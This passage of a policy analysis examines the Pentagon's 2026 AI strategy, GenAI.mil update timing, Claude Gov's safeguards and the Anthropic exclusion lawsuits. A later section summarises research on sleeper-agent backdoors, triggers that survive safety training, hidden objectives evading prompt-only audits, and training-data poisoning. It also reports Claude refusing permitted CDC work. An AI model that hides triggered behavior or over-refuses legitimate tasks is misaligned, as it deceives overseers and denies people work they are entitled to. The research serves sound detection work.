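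The objectivity criterion is harder to apply. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy*, by the analyst Vincent Carchidi, argues that developers can only approximate a standard of "objectively truthful" answers, particularly on open-ended questions. If he is right, officials will have a lot of discretion in deciding which models pass, more than the word "benchmark" suggests.

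Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment 180 days, until July 8, 2026, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He also wrote that the Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Both passages concern usage terms and don't directly cover refusals a model learned in training, so a developer could accept the clause and still deliver a model that declines some lawful requests. The memorandum addresses training mainly by banning "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers.

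The clause rules out some suppliers before anyone tests a model. OpenAI and Google accepted similar wording well before the deadline, and Anthropic refused it. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) objects that the clause holds AI only to the legal standard for any use of force, while the Pentagon's older preference for "meaningful human control" over autonomous weapons remains in place. Commanders could interpret that preference differently or ignore it.

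Another instruction makes a model easier to remove by requiring program managers to buy AI systems whose parts the military can replace "at commercial velocity". The documentation has to be good enough for another company to connect a substitute without help from the prime contractor, which holds the main contract. Forecast International sees this largely as a continuation of existing policy. If the requirement works, officials can more credibly threaten to switch developers, because the system around the model would stay in place. But it doesn't help officials keep a model, because it gives the government no right to the weights. A substitute that connects properly may also respond differently to the same instructions.

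Ordinary users also have some influence. Hegseth told CDAO to measure how much people use AI systems and how the systems contribute to their missions, and to rely mainly on those figures when deciding what to fund or phase out. Staff choose their own model on GenAI.mil. A defense official quoted in Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) liked Gemini for search and ChatGPT for text, and wanted people to be able to use whichever they prefer for a task. Thousands of these choices could eventually count for more than any official's judgment of which model is best.

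### OpenAI's 2026 releases as an example

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on March 5, 2026 (Nolan, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, 2026), and GPT-5.5 on April 23 (OpenAI, *Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026). Axios reported that the public would get GPT-5.6, including its most capable version, Sol, on July 9 (*GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra followed on September 3 (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2 Astra on November 17 (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

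The table shows what would have happened if the Pentagon had started using each of these models on the last day of the 30-day limit.

| Model | Release | Day 30 | Next release | Gap in days | Days in use as the newest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 5 | April 4 | April 23 | 49 | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23 | May 23 | July 9 | 77 | 47 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 9 | August 8 | September 3 | 56 | 26 |
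| GPT-6 Astra | September 3 | October 3 | November 17 | 75 | 45 |

Between March 5 and November 17, the Pentagon would have had OpenAI's newest top model in use on 137 of 257 days, or 53 percent. It would also still have used models that were "months old". GPT-5.5 would have been 107 days old when GPT-5.6 Sol replaced it on August 8. The target can limit how far the military lags behind the public, but the age of its models depends mostly on how often developers release new ones.

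The schedule is harder to follow for OpenAI's cheaper models. *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* announced two of them, and OpenAI's list of releases dates the announcement to September 22. GPT-6.1 Sol came out seven days later, on September 29. If "latest models" includes these, the deadline for GPT-6 Sol fell on October 22, more than three weeks after OpenAI had replaced it. Officials would have had to finish testing an outdated version or drop it and start again.

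OpenAI also releases models in stages. It opened a limited preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, according to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). If the 30 days ran from the preview, the Pentagon's deadline would have been July 26 rather than August 8. Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra also went first to a limited set of organizations, with access for paying ChatGPT customers to follow "in the coming days". Whether "public release" means the limited release or the wider one, OpenAI sets the date. If it decides not to release a model, as with GPT-6.1 Astra, the Pentagon has no deadline to meet.

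The example involves only one developer, but GenAI.mil now carries models from three. OpenAI's four gaps between top-model releases average 64 days. If the other two companies released at the same pace, officials would receive a new top model about every three weeks, and they would often have to start testing one before they had finished testing another.

### What testing fits into 30 days

Hegseth did not say who should check a new version's behavior before the military uses it. He told officials to eliminate "blockers" to "test and evaluation and certification" and to authorizations to operate, the approvals a system needs before it can run on a network. That could mean faster testing or less of it. He also ordered the under secretary for research and engineering to set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The board therefore cannot waive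 testing that Congress requires by law, but it can waive many of the Pentagon's own rules.

A former defense official who took part in security tests told Nextgov that preparing a model is "arduous". For GenAI.mil's security, the Defense Information Systems Agency builds the environment in which the model runs, and the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out. Staff also have to find computing capacity, track users and their security conditions, compile the data the model will use and anticipate what people will ask it.

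Much of this work should be needed only once per product, since later versions can run in the same environment. So thirty days is more realistic for an update than for adding a new developer to the portal. But the official described only security checks. Someone would also have to compare the new version's answers with the old one's on military tasks, and the published accounts of GenAI.mil do not identify who does this.

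Officials could do part of that comparison within the 30 days. If they keep a good set of test questions, computers can run thousands of them on both versions within days, leaving staff a few weeks to examine the answers that changed. Longer trials would be harder to fit in. OpenAI says it spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in GPT-5.6 and strengthening its safeguards, even though it had built the system itself.

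Realistic military tasks can also take longer than the testing period. According to SecureWorld (2026), the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used GenAI.mil to write a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, rather than the usual six to nine months. A trial that followed a new version through the same task from start to finish would still end 12 days after the 30-day deadline.

Officials could gain time by testing models before their public release. Notebookcheck reports that OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before putting it on general sale. The schedule that Hegseth told CDAO to arrange with vendors could include early copies for military testers, and then the 30 days would cover only the last stage. But unless a contract already requires those copies, the developer has to agree to provide them, so officials would rely more on the developer.

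### How quickly models reached GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil on December 9, 2025 with one company's product, Google's Gemini for Government, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). Officials said then that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would soon follow, Vincent reported. The dispute with Anthropic ended the plan for Claude, and ChatGPT and Grok took much longer to arrive than officials had announced.

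In January 2026 Hegseth said that Grok would go live "later this month", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. It went live on August 31, seven months late. On February 9, OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would join the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon called that deal a "direct execution" of the January strategy, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military*. In June an OpenAI official promised a launch in "early July", according to Defense One's *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says* (2026). ChatGPT Mil, the military version, went live on the same day as Grok, 203 days after OpenAI's announcement.

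These delays concern new suppliers. The best public evidence on updates comes from Google, which was already on the portal. In April the Pentagon gave all GenAI.mil users access to Gemini 3.1 Pro, "only eight weeks behind all the commercial customers", according to Karen Dahut, who runs Google's public sector business (Nextgov, *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). That is nearly twice the 30-day target, although users had already been able to try the model in preview for several weeks. If a preview counts as deployment, Google may have come close to the target. *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says* (Salcedo, 2026) reports that the Pentagon added a second model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, at about the same time.

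An eight-week delay in fielding each OpenAI release in the table would have cut the military's time with the company's newest model from 137 days to 40. The military would never have used GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.6 Sol while either was OpenAI's latest.

Still, the military used to wait far longer. Microsoft needed 18 months to bring GPT-4 to its Top Secret government cloud, according to Forecast International. Part of the difference is that a Top Secret network is harder to reach than GenAI.mil, but some of the improvement is probably real. Dahut attributes Google's speed to running government work on its commercial cloud, where the work is kept separate by software instead of in physically separate data centers. She says this lets Google get new software approved faster than its competitors. She has a product to sell, but if she is right, Hegseth's criterion favors companies with a suitable cloud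 of their own, whatever the quality of their models.

ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government, which arrived on August 31, are harder to judge because the Department of War did not name the model version behind either product in its announcements. OpenAI's newest generally available top model that day was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was 53 days old. If ChatGPT Mil used a generally available OpenAI model, that model was either outside the 30 days or no longer the company's best. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra three days after ChatGPT Mil arrived.

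Leaving out the version also makes it hard for outsiders to enforce the rule. To find out whether CDAO was meeting Hegseth's target, a member of Congress would have to ask for the version numbers and the date of each change. The same information would help users work out why the portal's answers differed from last month's.

GenAI.mil is also the easiest place to meet the target. It handles unclassified work, and neither the Pentagon nor OpenAI intends to use its models for combat, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026). No comparable dates are public for classified networks, where a late or faulty update could do more harm.

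### Speed and its costs

The main argument for speed is military competition. Hegseth called military AI a race in which "speed wins". Gavin Kliger, the Pentagon's chief data officer, told Nextgov that China's government has "effectively a controlling relationship" with its private companies, and that the Pentagon therefore needs to work closely with American developers. If rivals field better models sooner, American troops could be slower to spot a threat or plan a response.

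Under this argument, the 30 days should run from public release, because rivals can begin using the model at roughly the same time. According to Notebookcheck, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is particularly good at finding software flaws and fixing bugs. An attacker who bought such a model in July would have an advantage over military defenders who received it in September. Developers can reduce this risk by limiting dangerous functions to trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra's strongest cyber capabilities.

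Newer models can also cost less. OpenAI advertised GPT-6.1 Sol as nearly as capable as Astra at one-fifth of the price per token, the unit of text for which developers charge. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI just launched GPT-6.2*, the company also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than a third of the estimated cost per task. These are OpenAI's own figures. GenAI.mil had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*), so even a modest saving per task would add up.

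The Pentagon's examples of success give less support to the 30-day target. Nextgov reported that a user at Navy Recruiting Command built a personnel database in three months instead of several years, and that a laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency cut the drafting of work statements "from weeks to hours". Both examples compare work done with AI to work done without it, so they support giving staff a good model but don't show how much staff would lose by using one that was two months behind.

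In the memorandum, Hegseth ranked the dangers of moving too slowly above those of "imperfect alignment". Alignment is how closely a model's behavior matches what people want from it. He offered no evidence for this ranking, and it is unlikely to hold for every use. Someone can correct a form if a model misreads a travel policy, but if it misidentifies a building in a list of possible targets, people may die before anyone notices.

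Frequent updates also affect the tools people have already built on a model. By April, GenAI.mil users had created more than 100,000 agents to do tasks for them. Many creators needed little coding experience or training. When the Pentagon replaces the underlying model, any of these agents may behave differently, and a central test of the new version can't cover them all. Owners would have to recheck their agents after each update, perhaps every two months, and some owners will have moved to another post.

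Slower updates would not remove all such risks. Grok took more than eight months to reach GenAI.mil after the Pentagon first agreed to add it, and the launch still drew criticism. Senator Warren had complained in 2025 about the model's antisemitic answers, and SecureWorld questions whether the government version differs enough from the commercial one to avoid its faults. Months of security work do little to address these concerns if nobody examines how the model behaves.

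The case for a short deadline is strongest for cyber defense and routine office work, where delay is harmful or mistakes are easy to correct, and weakest for intelligence and targeting. Hegseth set the same target for "all echelons", and the word "enables" leaves officials room to take longer where the stakes are higher. But he also ordered monthly reports on "deployment velocity" for the strategy's main projects, which include GenAI.mil and AI agents for battle management. Officials can improve those figures by fielding a version quickly, but not by keeping out a faulty one.

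## Claude Gov: what Anthropic could change before and after delivery

Testing a new version protects the military only if the developer can't change the model afterwards. The Pentagon and Anthropic argued about this in court in 2026, after the Pentagon excluded the company from its supply chain. In sworn statements and briefs, they described who could do what to Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security customers, once it was running on a military network. These filings are far more detailed than anything public about the other developers' models.

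Most of it comes from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California issued on August 27. Summary judgment lets a judge decide a case without a trial when the two sides do not dispute the important facts. Lin called many of the technical facts "undisputed" because the government offered no evidence against them, which does not imply that a neutral expert had examined the system.

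### How a version reached the network

American intelligence and defense agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov through Anthropic's platform partners since March 2025. The day before the talks collapsed, Amodei (2026) said in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic was the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks and the first to build custom models for national security customers. He listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among Claude's uses.

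Well before the dispute, the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency spent 18 months vetting Anthropic and granted it a Top Secret facility clearance, which allows a company to support classified projects. In June 2025 the government also authorized Claude for unclassified work at Impact Levels 4 and 5. Like the cloud authorizations, these approvals did not cover the model's answers, which were left to separate tests.

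Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, described in a sworn declaration how a version of Claude Gov reached military users. Anthropic trains the model and hands it to the Pentagon or to a prime contractor. The cloud provider and the Pentagon then each run security tests and evaluate the model independently. Testers give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with those of baseline models and of people. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these evaluations, though it responds to feedback and requests. The Pentagon can approve the model for operational use only after the evaluations.

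According to Ramasamy, from that point the model can't degrade or change by itself, and Anthropic can't access it, alter it, shut it down or see the prompts that military users type. A maker of ordinary software can often fix a fault by replacing a few lines of code, but Anthropic has to train a new Claude model to replace the old one completely, and the new model goes through the same tests and approval. So officials decided what to install and when, from the models Anthropic chose to offer.

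Ramasamy's account deserves some caution because his employer has a great deal of money at stake in the case. But the government, which has its own staff on these networks and had a strong incentive to contradict him, filed no contrary evidence. Its lawyers also relied on his description of the testing in one of their arguments. That makes his declaration considerably stronger evidence than a company press statement. The main gap is the quality of the testing, because the judge's summary gives no figures for how many prompts the testers used, how long they took or how often they rejected a version.

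### Which safeguards came with the model

The version of Claude that Anthropic sells to businesses has three layers of protection: its training, safeguards that look for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy.

Claude Gov's real-time safeguards were much weaker. A monitoring tool recorded a risk score for each prompt, but it could not block anything or affect the model's behavior. A high score might have helped someone with access to find misuse, but Anthropic could not see the scores.

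The usage policy was also looser. By January 2026, the Pentagon's platform partners had accepted a policy that allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. It still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, the two limits over which the negotiations failed. The district court described this policy as purely contractual, because Anthropic could not technically enforce it or directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

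Suppose an analyst had used Claude Gov to monitor Americans on a large scale. Anthropic would have had to hear about it from someone else, such as a partner company or a journalist. It could then have complained of a breach of contract, but it could not have stopped the next prompt. The model might have declined the request because of its training, but no one at Anthropic would have made a decision about the case.

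If OpenAI has the discretion it claims over the filters on its classified models, it kept more technical control after delivery than Anthropic had, though it conceded more in its usage terms. The Pentagon accepted OpenAI's arrangement, which suggests that control over a running system was not its main objection to Anthropic's.

Anthropic had the most power over Claude's training, which was also the layer that mattered most to the D.C. Circuit appeals court. The majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) describes how the company builds restrictions into Claude. Anthropic has disabled the model from helping to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. It also trains Claude to follow a written "constitution". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, said this document contains general principles, including respect for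 privacy and political freedom.

A buyer can predict a model's behavior less easily from general principles than from a list of forbidden subjects. A model trained to protect privacy might refuse a lawful intelligence task that nobody at Anthropic had considered. It is unclear how far this applied to Claude Gov, because the district court found only that it has some of the commercial model's protections. Training is also imprecise, and Kaplan acknowledged that a model can respond in ways its trainers did not want and that the danger grows when it acts with little supervision. Anthropic could shape almost everything about Claude Gov before delivery, but it could not guarantee how the model would behave.

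### The claim that Anthropic could switch Claude off

The government's case against Anthropic relied on a four-page memo of March 2, 2026 by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with the company. Michael wrote that Anthropic could disable its technology or change the model's behavior during a military operation if it thought the Pentagon had crossed one of its limits. He also warned of "drift", in which Claude would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data. In his view, the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

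He repeated the main charge in a March 17 declaration, calling it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or cut off Claude before or during an operation. Neither document explained how they could do so. Anthropic denied that it was possible. In an April filing to the appeals court, the company wrote that it could not see its deployed models, had no technical control over them and had no "kill switch", according to Axios' *Anthropic*.

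The government then backed away from the shutdown claim. In a second declaration on March 24, a week after the first, Michael left it out and discussed only the risk in new versions. In a later filing, government lawyers wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". By the summer they were basing their argument on the danger of the company supplying a "poisoned" update.

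Lin treated the lack of any supporting evidence as a concession that the original fear was "entirely unfounded". The government dropped the claim without announcing that Michael had been wrong, but the difference matters little in practice, because the government no longer maintains that Anthropic could reach a Claude Gov model already in use.

| What the government first claimed | Anthropic's evidence | What the government argued later |
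|---|---|---|
| Anthropic could shut Claude off during an operation | It has no access to a deployed model and no way to shut it down | Claim dropped |
| Anthropic could alter a model in use | A deployed model stays fixed until a new one replaces it | Claim dropped |
| Claude could "drift" as Anthropic adds data | A deployed model can't change by itself | Not pursued at summary judgment |
| Anthropic could put hidden changes into a new version | The Pentagon and the cloud provider test each version first | Claim maintained |

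Michael also wrote that Anthropic had asked for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that the company's leaders had said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to request an exception to one of the two limits. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operations beyond its usage policy.

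Having to call Anthropic for an exception would have been a serious problem for a commander with minutes to act, even though the company could not have enforced the requirement through the model. If Anthropic had refused, Claude Gov would have kept running as before, but the officer would have had to choose between breaking the contract and not using the tool for that task. Michael had reason to object to such a term, but he could avoid it by refusing to sign or by buying from another company, without having to show that Anthropic controlled the system.

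### What remained: the next version

The government still maintained that Anthropic trains the model and supplies its successors. Its lawyers wrote that the company could secretly change a model's behavior in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, whatever the contract allowed. This argument concerns changes made before delivery, which Ramasamy's evidence about access to deployed models does not address.

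James Harlow of the Justice Department developed this argument at a hearing on July 30, which Parloff (2026) summarized live for the legal site Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. Harlow compared Claude with a rifle, which a buyer can take apart to check that it meets the specification. He argued that nobody can inspect a model that way, and that the developer knows far more about it than the customer does. The company could therefore adopt a new policy and build it into a model without disclosing it. He also argued that the Pentagon must keep installing new models because it needs the latest ones, and that each gives the developer another opportunity to add an undisclosed restriction.

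Harlow was right that more updates mean more opportunities. At the pace of OpenAI's top releases in 2026, a buyer that follows Hegseth's 30-day order has to decide about six times a year whether to trust new weights from the same developer. With an older version, users have at least seen what it does over months of work. By asking for quick updates, the Pentagon increased its exposure to the risk its lawyers described.

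Lin asked whether the same wasn't true of drones, since any new shipment might contain a component that makes them self-destruct. Harlow answered that AI models are much more opaque than hardware or even ordinary software. Anthropic's lawyer, Michael Mongan, replied that every leading AI company makes opaque models and has inside knowledge of them. He added that a real saboteur would promise the customer anything and avoid a public fight over contract terms.

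Mongan's first reply matters more for the Pentagon's choice of models. Lin recorded in her order the government's concession that Claude itself is no riskier than any other "black box" model. The government said Anthropic differed from other suppliers because it had lost officials' trust. Officials who distrust the people who train a model may reasonably prefer another supplier, but they can't inspect that supplier's weights any more easily, and its executives may also hold unpublished views about war and surveillance.

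The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gave two more reasons for doubting the danger. The government did not dispute that the Pentagon controls when it deploys a future Anthropic model, so an official who distrusts a new version can keep using the old one. The Pentagon had also begun auditing the Anthropic technology it already used, looking for malicious or unintended changes, and its lawyers did not claim that the audit had found any wrongdoing.

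A month later the appeals court upheld a separate exclusion under another statute, and its majority gave much more weight to Anthropic's power over training. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory "push" updates to it.

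On the undisputed evidence, Anthropic could offer a new model but had no way to install it, so "push" is misleading if it suggests an automatic update like a phone's. The majority's reasoning about training is stronger. The right to reject a version is useful only if officials can find out what is wrong with it, and Ramasamy's declaration establishes that tests took place but not how much they would reveal.

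### The refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention

The government's main example of a restriction that got in the way came from a civilian agency. In 2025, Claude refused some prompts from staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial version, not Claude Gov. When Anthropic learned of the problem, it worked with the government and partner companies to make the model suitable for the agency's work. An email in the court record describes the issue as "almost resolved".

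At the July hearing, Harlow said this demonstrated what the Pentagon feared, because a guardrail had stopped an agency from using Claude for a permitted purpose. He argued that the same thing could endanger troops and civilians in a military setting. The D.C. Circuit majority also noted that Claude's restrictions had blocked government users more than once.

Lin pointed out that the CDC had a model with commercial restrictions, and found nothing to indicate that the agency suspected malice or even negligence. Anthropic trains its public models to refuse questions that might help ordinary customers get biological weapons, and an agency that studies diseases will naturally ask similar questions. Anthropic makes separate models for national security users partly to avoid such conflicts. The incident is therefore poor evidence of how Claude Gov would have behaved and no evidence of sabotage.

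It does support a more modest concern, because the agency's staff ran into the restriction while working and needed the developer's help to get past it. That is tolerable when the question can wait a week, but a military unit that couldn't wait would have to switch to another model or do the work by hand. The published account doesn't show whether the refusals came from the weights, a filter or a standing instruction, so it is unclear whether a buyer with its own copy of the model could have fixed the problem alone.

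When a model refuses a request, the user can see that it has declined and look for another way. Harlow's more worrying possibility was a change that nobody notices, such as one that makes the model give weaker advice on one kind of operation while still answering every question. Whether testers could find such a change is a technical question, and neither court had much evidence on it.

### Can a buyer find behavior that a developer has trained in?

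Testers who use realistic prompts can find any fault that is common on prompts of that type. Suppose a new version wrongly refuses one in 1,000 requests for a certain kind of analysis. If the refusals are random, a test with 1,000 such requests would miss the fault about 37 percent of the time (0.999^1000), and a test with 3,000 would miss it about 5 percent of the time. Computers can run that many prompts quickly, so a moderately careful buyer should detect the ordinary differences between two versions, such as a general increase in caution, if it tests the right subjects.

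This reasoning fails when the model has a backdoor, a behavior that depends on a trigger such as a date, a place name or an unusual phrase. Testers who never type the trigger will never see the behavior, however many prompts they run.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, deliberately built backdoors into models. They trained some to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. They then applied three standard methods of safety training, including one in which researchers search for prompts that provoke bad behavior and train the model against it. The backdoors survived and were most persistent in the largest models. Training against bad behavior sometimes taught the model to recognize its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the trigger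 appeared.

The models in that study are now several generations old, and the researchers had planted the behavior themselves. The experiment showed that a backdoor can survive such training, but it didn't test whether developers' products contain any. A few months later MacDiarmid and colleagues, also at Anthropic, found in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024) that they could usually tell from a model's internal activity when it was about to misbehave. Their detectors scored above 99 percent on a measure where guessing would score 50 percent. They cautioned that artificial backdoors might be easier to detect this way than natural ones. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which a customer who only sends prompts doesn't have.

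Access to the model made a large difference in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks and colleagues. One group of researchers trained a model with the hidden aim of giving whatever answers it predicted the scoring programs used in training would favor, including answers that exploited those programs' errors. Four other teams, who did not know the aim, then tried to find it. The three that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed.

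That result comes from only four teams and one model, and a larger study complicates it. For *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as a secret loyalty to a country, and trained them not to reveal it when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with various tools. Tools that generated many varied prompts helped it more than methods for looking inside the model, which is encouraging for a buyer who can prompt a model but doesn't have its weights. But the agent found the behavior less often when the researchers had trained the model more intensively to hide it, as a saboteur presumably would.

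A buyer that holds the weights can also scan them for backdoors. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft built a scanner that exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples that taught them the backdoor. It detected 36 of 41 models that gave a fixed response to a trigger, and flagged none of 13 clean models. Fixed responses are easy to detect, but a model that subtly worsens its advice on one subject has no single output for a scanner to look for.

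Ramasamy described testing by prompts, which puts the Pentagon closer to the fourth team in the 2025 study than to the other three. Government systems held copies of Claude Gov's weights, but officials do not gain permission to analyze weights just because a cloud provider has them, and the published findings do not show whether officials had that permission. To match the conditions under which the three teams succeeded, officials would also have needed Anthropic's training data. Developers guard that data closely, though a customer as large as the Pentagon could ask to see parts of it as a condition of buying.

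On the whole, this research supports Harlow's claim that a developer could hide something in a new version and that ordinary tests might miss it, but it does not support singling out Anthropic. Someone other than the developer could also be responsible. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor by adding 250 doctored documents to a model's training text. The same number worked on models with 600 million and 13 billion weights, although the larger had trained on more than 20 times as much text.

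The trigger in that experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones it tested. Still, developers collect much of their training text from the public internet, where an outsider can publish 250 documents without much trouble. A company could therefore deliver a compromised model without knowing it. If the Pentagon moved its work from Claude to another developer's model, it would have to repeat the same tests on the new model.

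## The exclusion of Anthropic and the two court rulings on it

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. Officials told Anthropic that it would first have to drop all its usage restrictions and let the military and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and launch a strike without a person deciding. By the end of February 2026 the president had ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude. Two federal courts later reached opposite results on whether the Pentagon could lawfully declare Anthropic a supply chain risk.

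### From negotiation to ultimatum

The order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes emails that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Emil Michael exchanged from December 4, 2025 to March 4, 2026. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run lethal weapons by itself and that, when used for surveillance, it might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He also argued that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address.

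A developer usually knows best how its model fails, so officials had reason to listen to Anthropic on reliability. But whether surveillance law is too weak is a question for Congress, and a company that answers it through a contract is making policy for one customer. Anthropic also said that dropping the two limits would contradict its values, but it was not trying to make the military keep Claude on its terms, since Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

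The two sides also argued about a military operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that press articles in the court record identify it as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in January. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had questioned Claude's use in the operation in a comment to a software vendor. The record does not show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities or the operation's legality, and Michael did not identify any attempt to stop Claude's use. Before the exclusion, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

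On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck. According to Heck, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He added that other vendors had never raised them and "would never hold any veto power" over the Pentagon. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners and other agencies.

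Hegseth also raised the opposite possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. This 1950 law lets the president require companies to fill national defense orders ahead of other work. It was the only measure in the dispute that would have given the government power over a developer's decision to supply a model. Hegseth chose the designation instead, so neither court decided whether the act would have allowed such an order. Dropping the two contractual limits would have been simple in principle, but an order to retrain Claude would have been much harder to enforce, because officials would have depended on Anthropic's own staff to do the work well.

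Amodei refused publicly on February 26. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company did not help with it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He also barred every company that did business with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic", even if it was unrelated to defense.

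The president had no formal part in awarding Anthropic its 2025 agreement, but he ordered the company's removal himself. Agencies obeyed quickly. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude the same day, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to authorize a Claude model that Saturday, and the National Nuclear Security Administration issued stop-work orders.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote his risk memo on Monday, March 2, and Hegseth signed determinations under two statutes on March 3. Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Within days, the Pentagon's chief information officer gave Pentagon components 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9, as the statutes required.

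### An "adversary" or "any person"

Congress wrote the older statute, section 3252 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, in 2010 because it worried that global supply chains left military systems open to attack. The newer one, section 4713 of title 41, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Both let an official exclude a supplier only after finding in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that "less intrusive measures are not reasonably available". They differ in whose conduct counts as a risk and what kind of conduct qualifies.

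| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What conduct | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" a system | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Main safeguard | Explanation to Congress of the alternatives considered | Notice to the supplier and a chance to respond, which can come later if the need is urgent |
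| Where a supplier can sue | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit only |
| Ruling on Anthropic | Set aside, August 27 | Upheld, September 25 |

"Adversary" and "subvert" suggest an enemy working in secret, while "any person" and "manipulate" in the 2018 statute could also describe a manufacturer that openly builds a limit into its own product. But the 2018 statute also mentions sabotage and malicious functions. The appeal depended largely on Anthropic's argument that these words show what Congress meant by the vaguer "manipulate" at the end of the list.

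### Judge Lin's ruling

Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She held that section 3252 covers covert acts, and that a supplier that openly states its contract terms is not an adversary. The government argued that Anthropic's public hostility made later sabotage more likely. Lin saw no basis for that inference, because nobody had identified any sign that the company had interfered with a military system or planned to.

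The government conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic, and that there were procedural errors in the designation. The Pentagon's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with the company. Michael said that reorganizations in 2025 had moved the task to his office. The statute requires Hegseth to tell Congress about the less intrusive measures he considered, but he did not discuss them in the identical letters he sent to six congressional committees.

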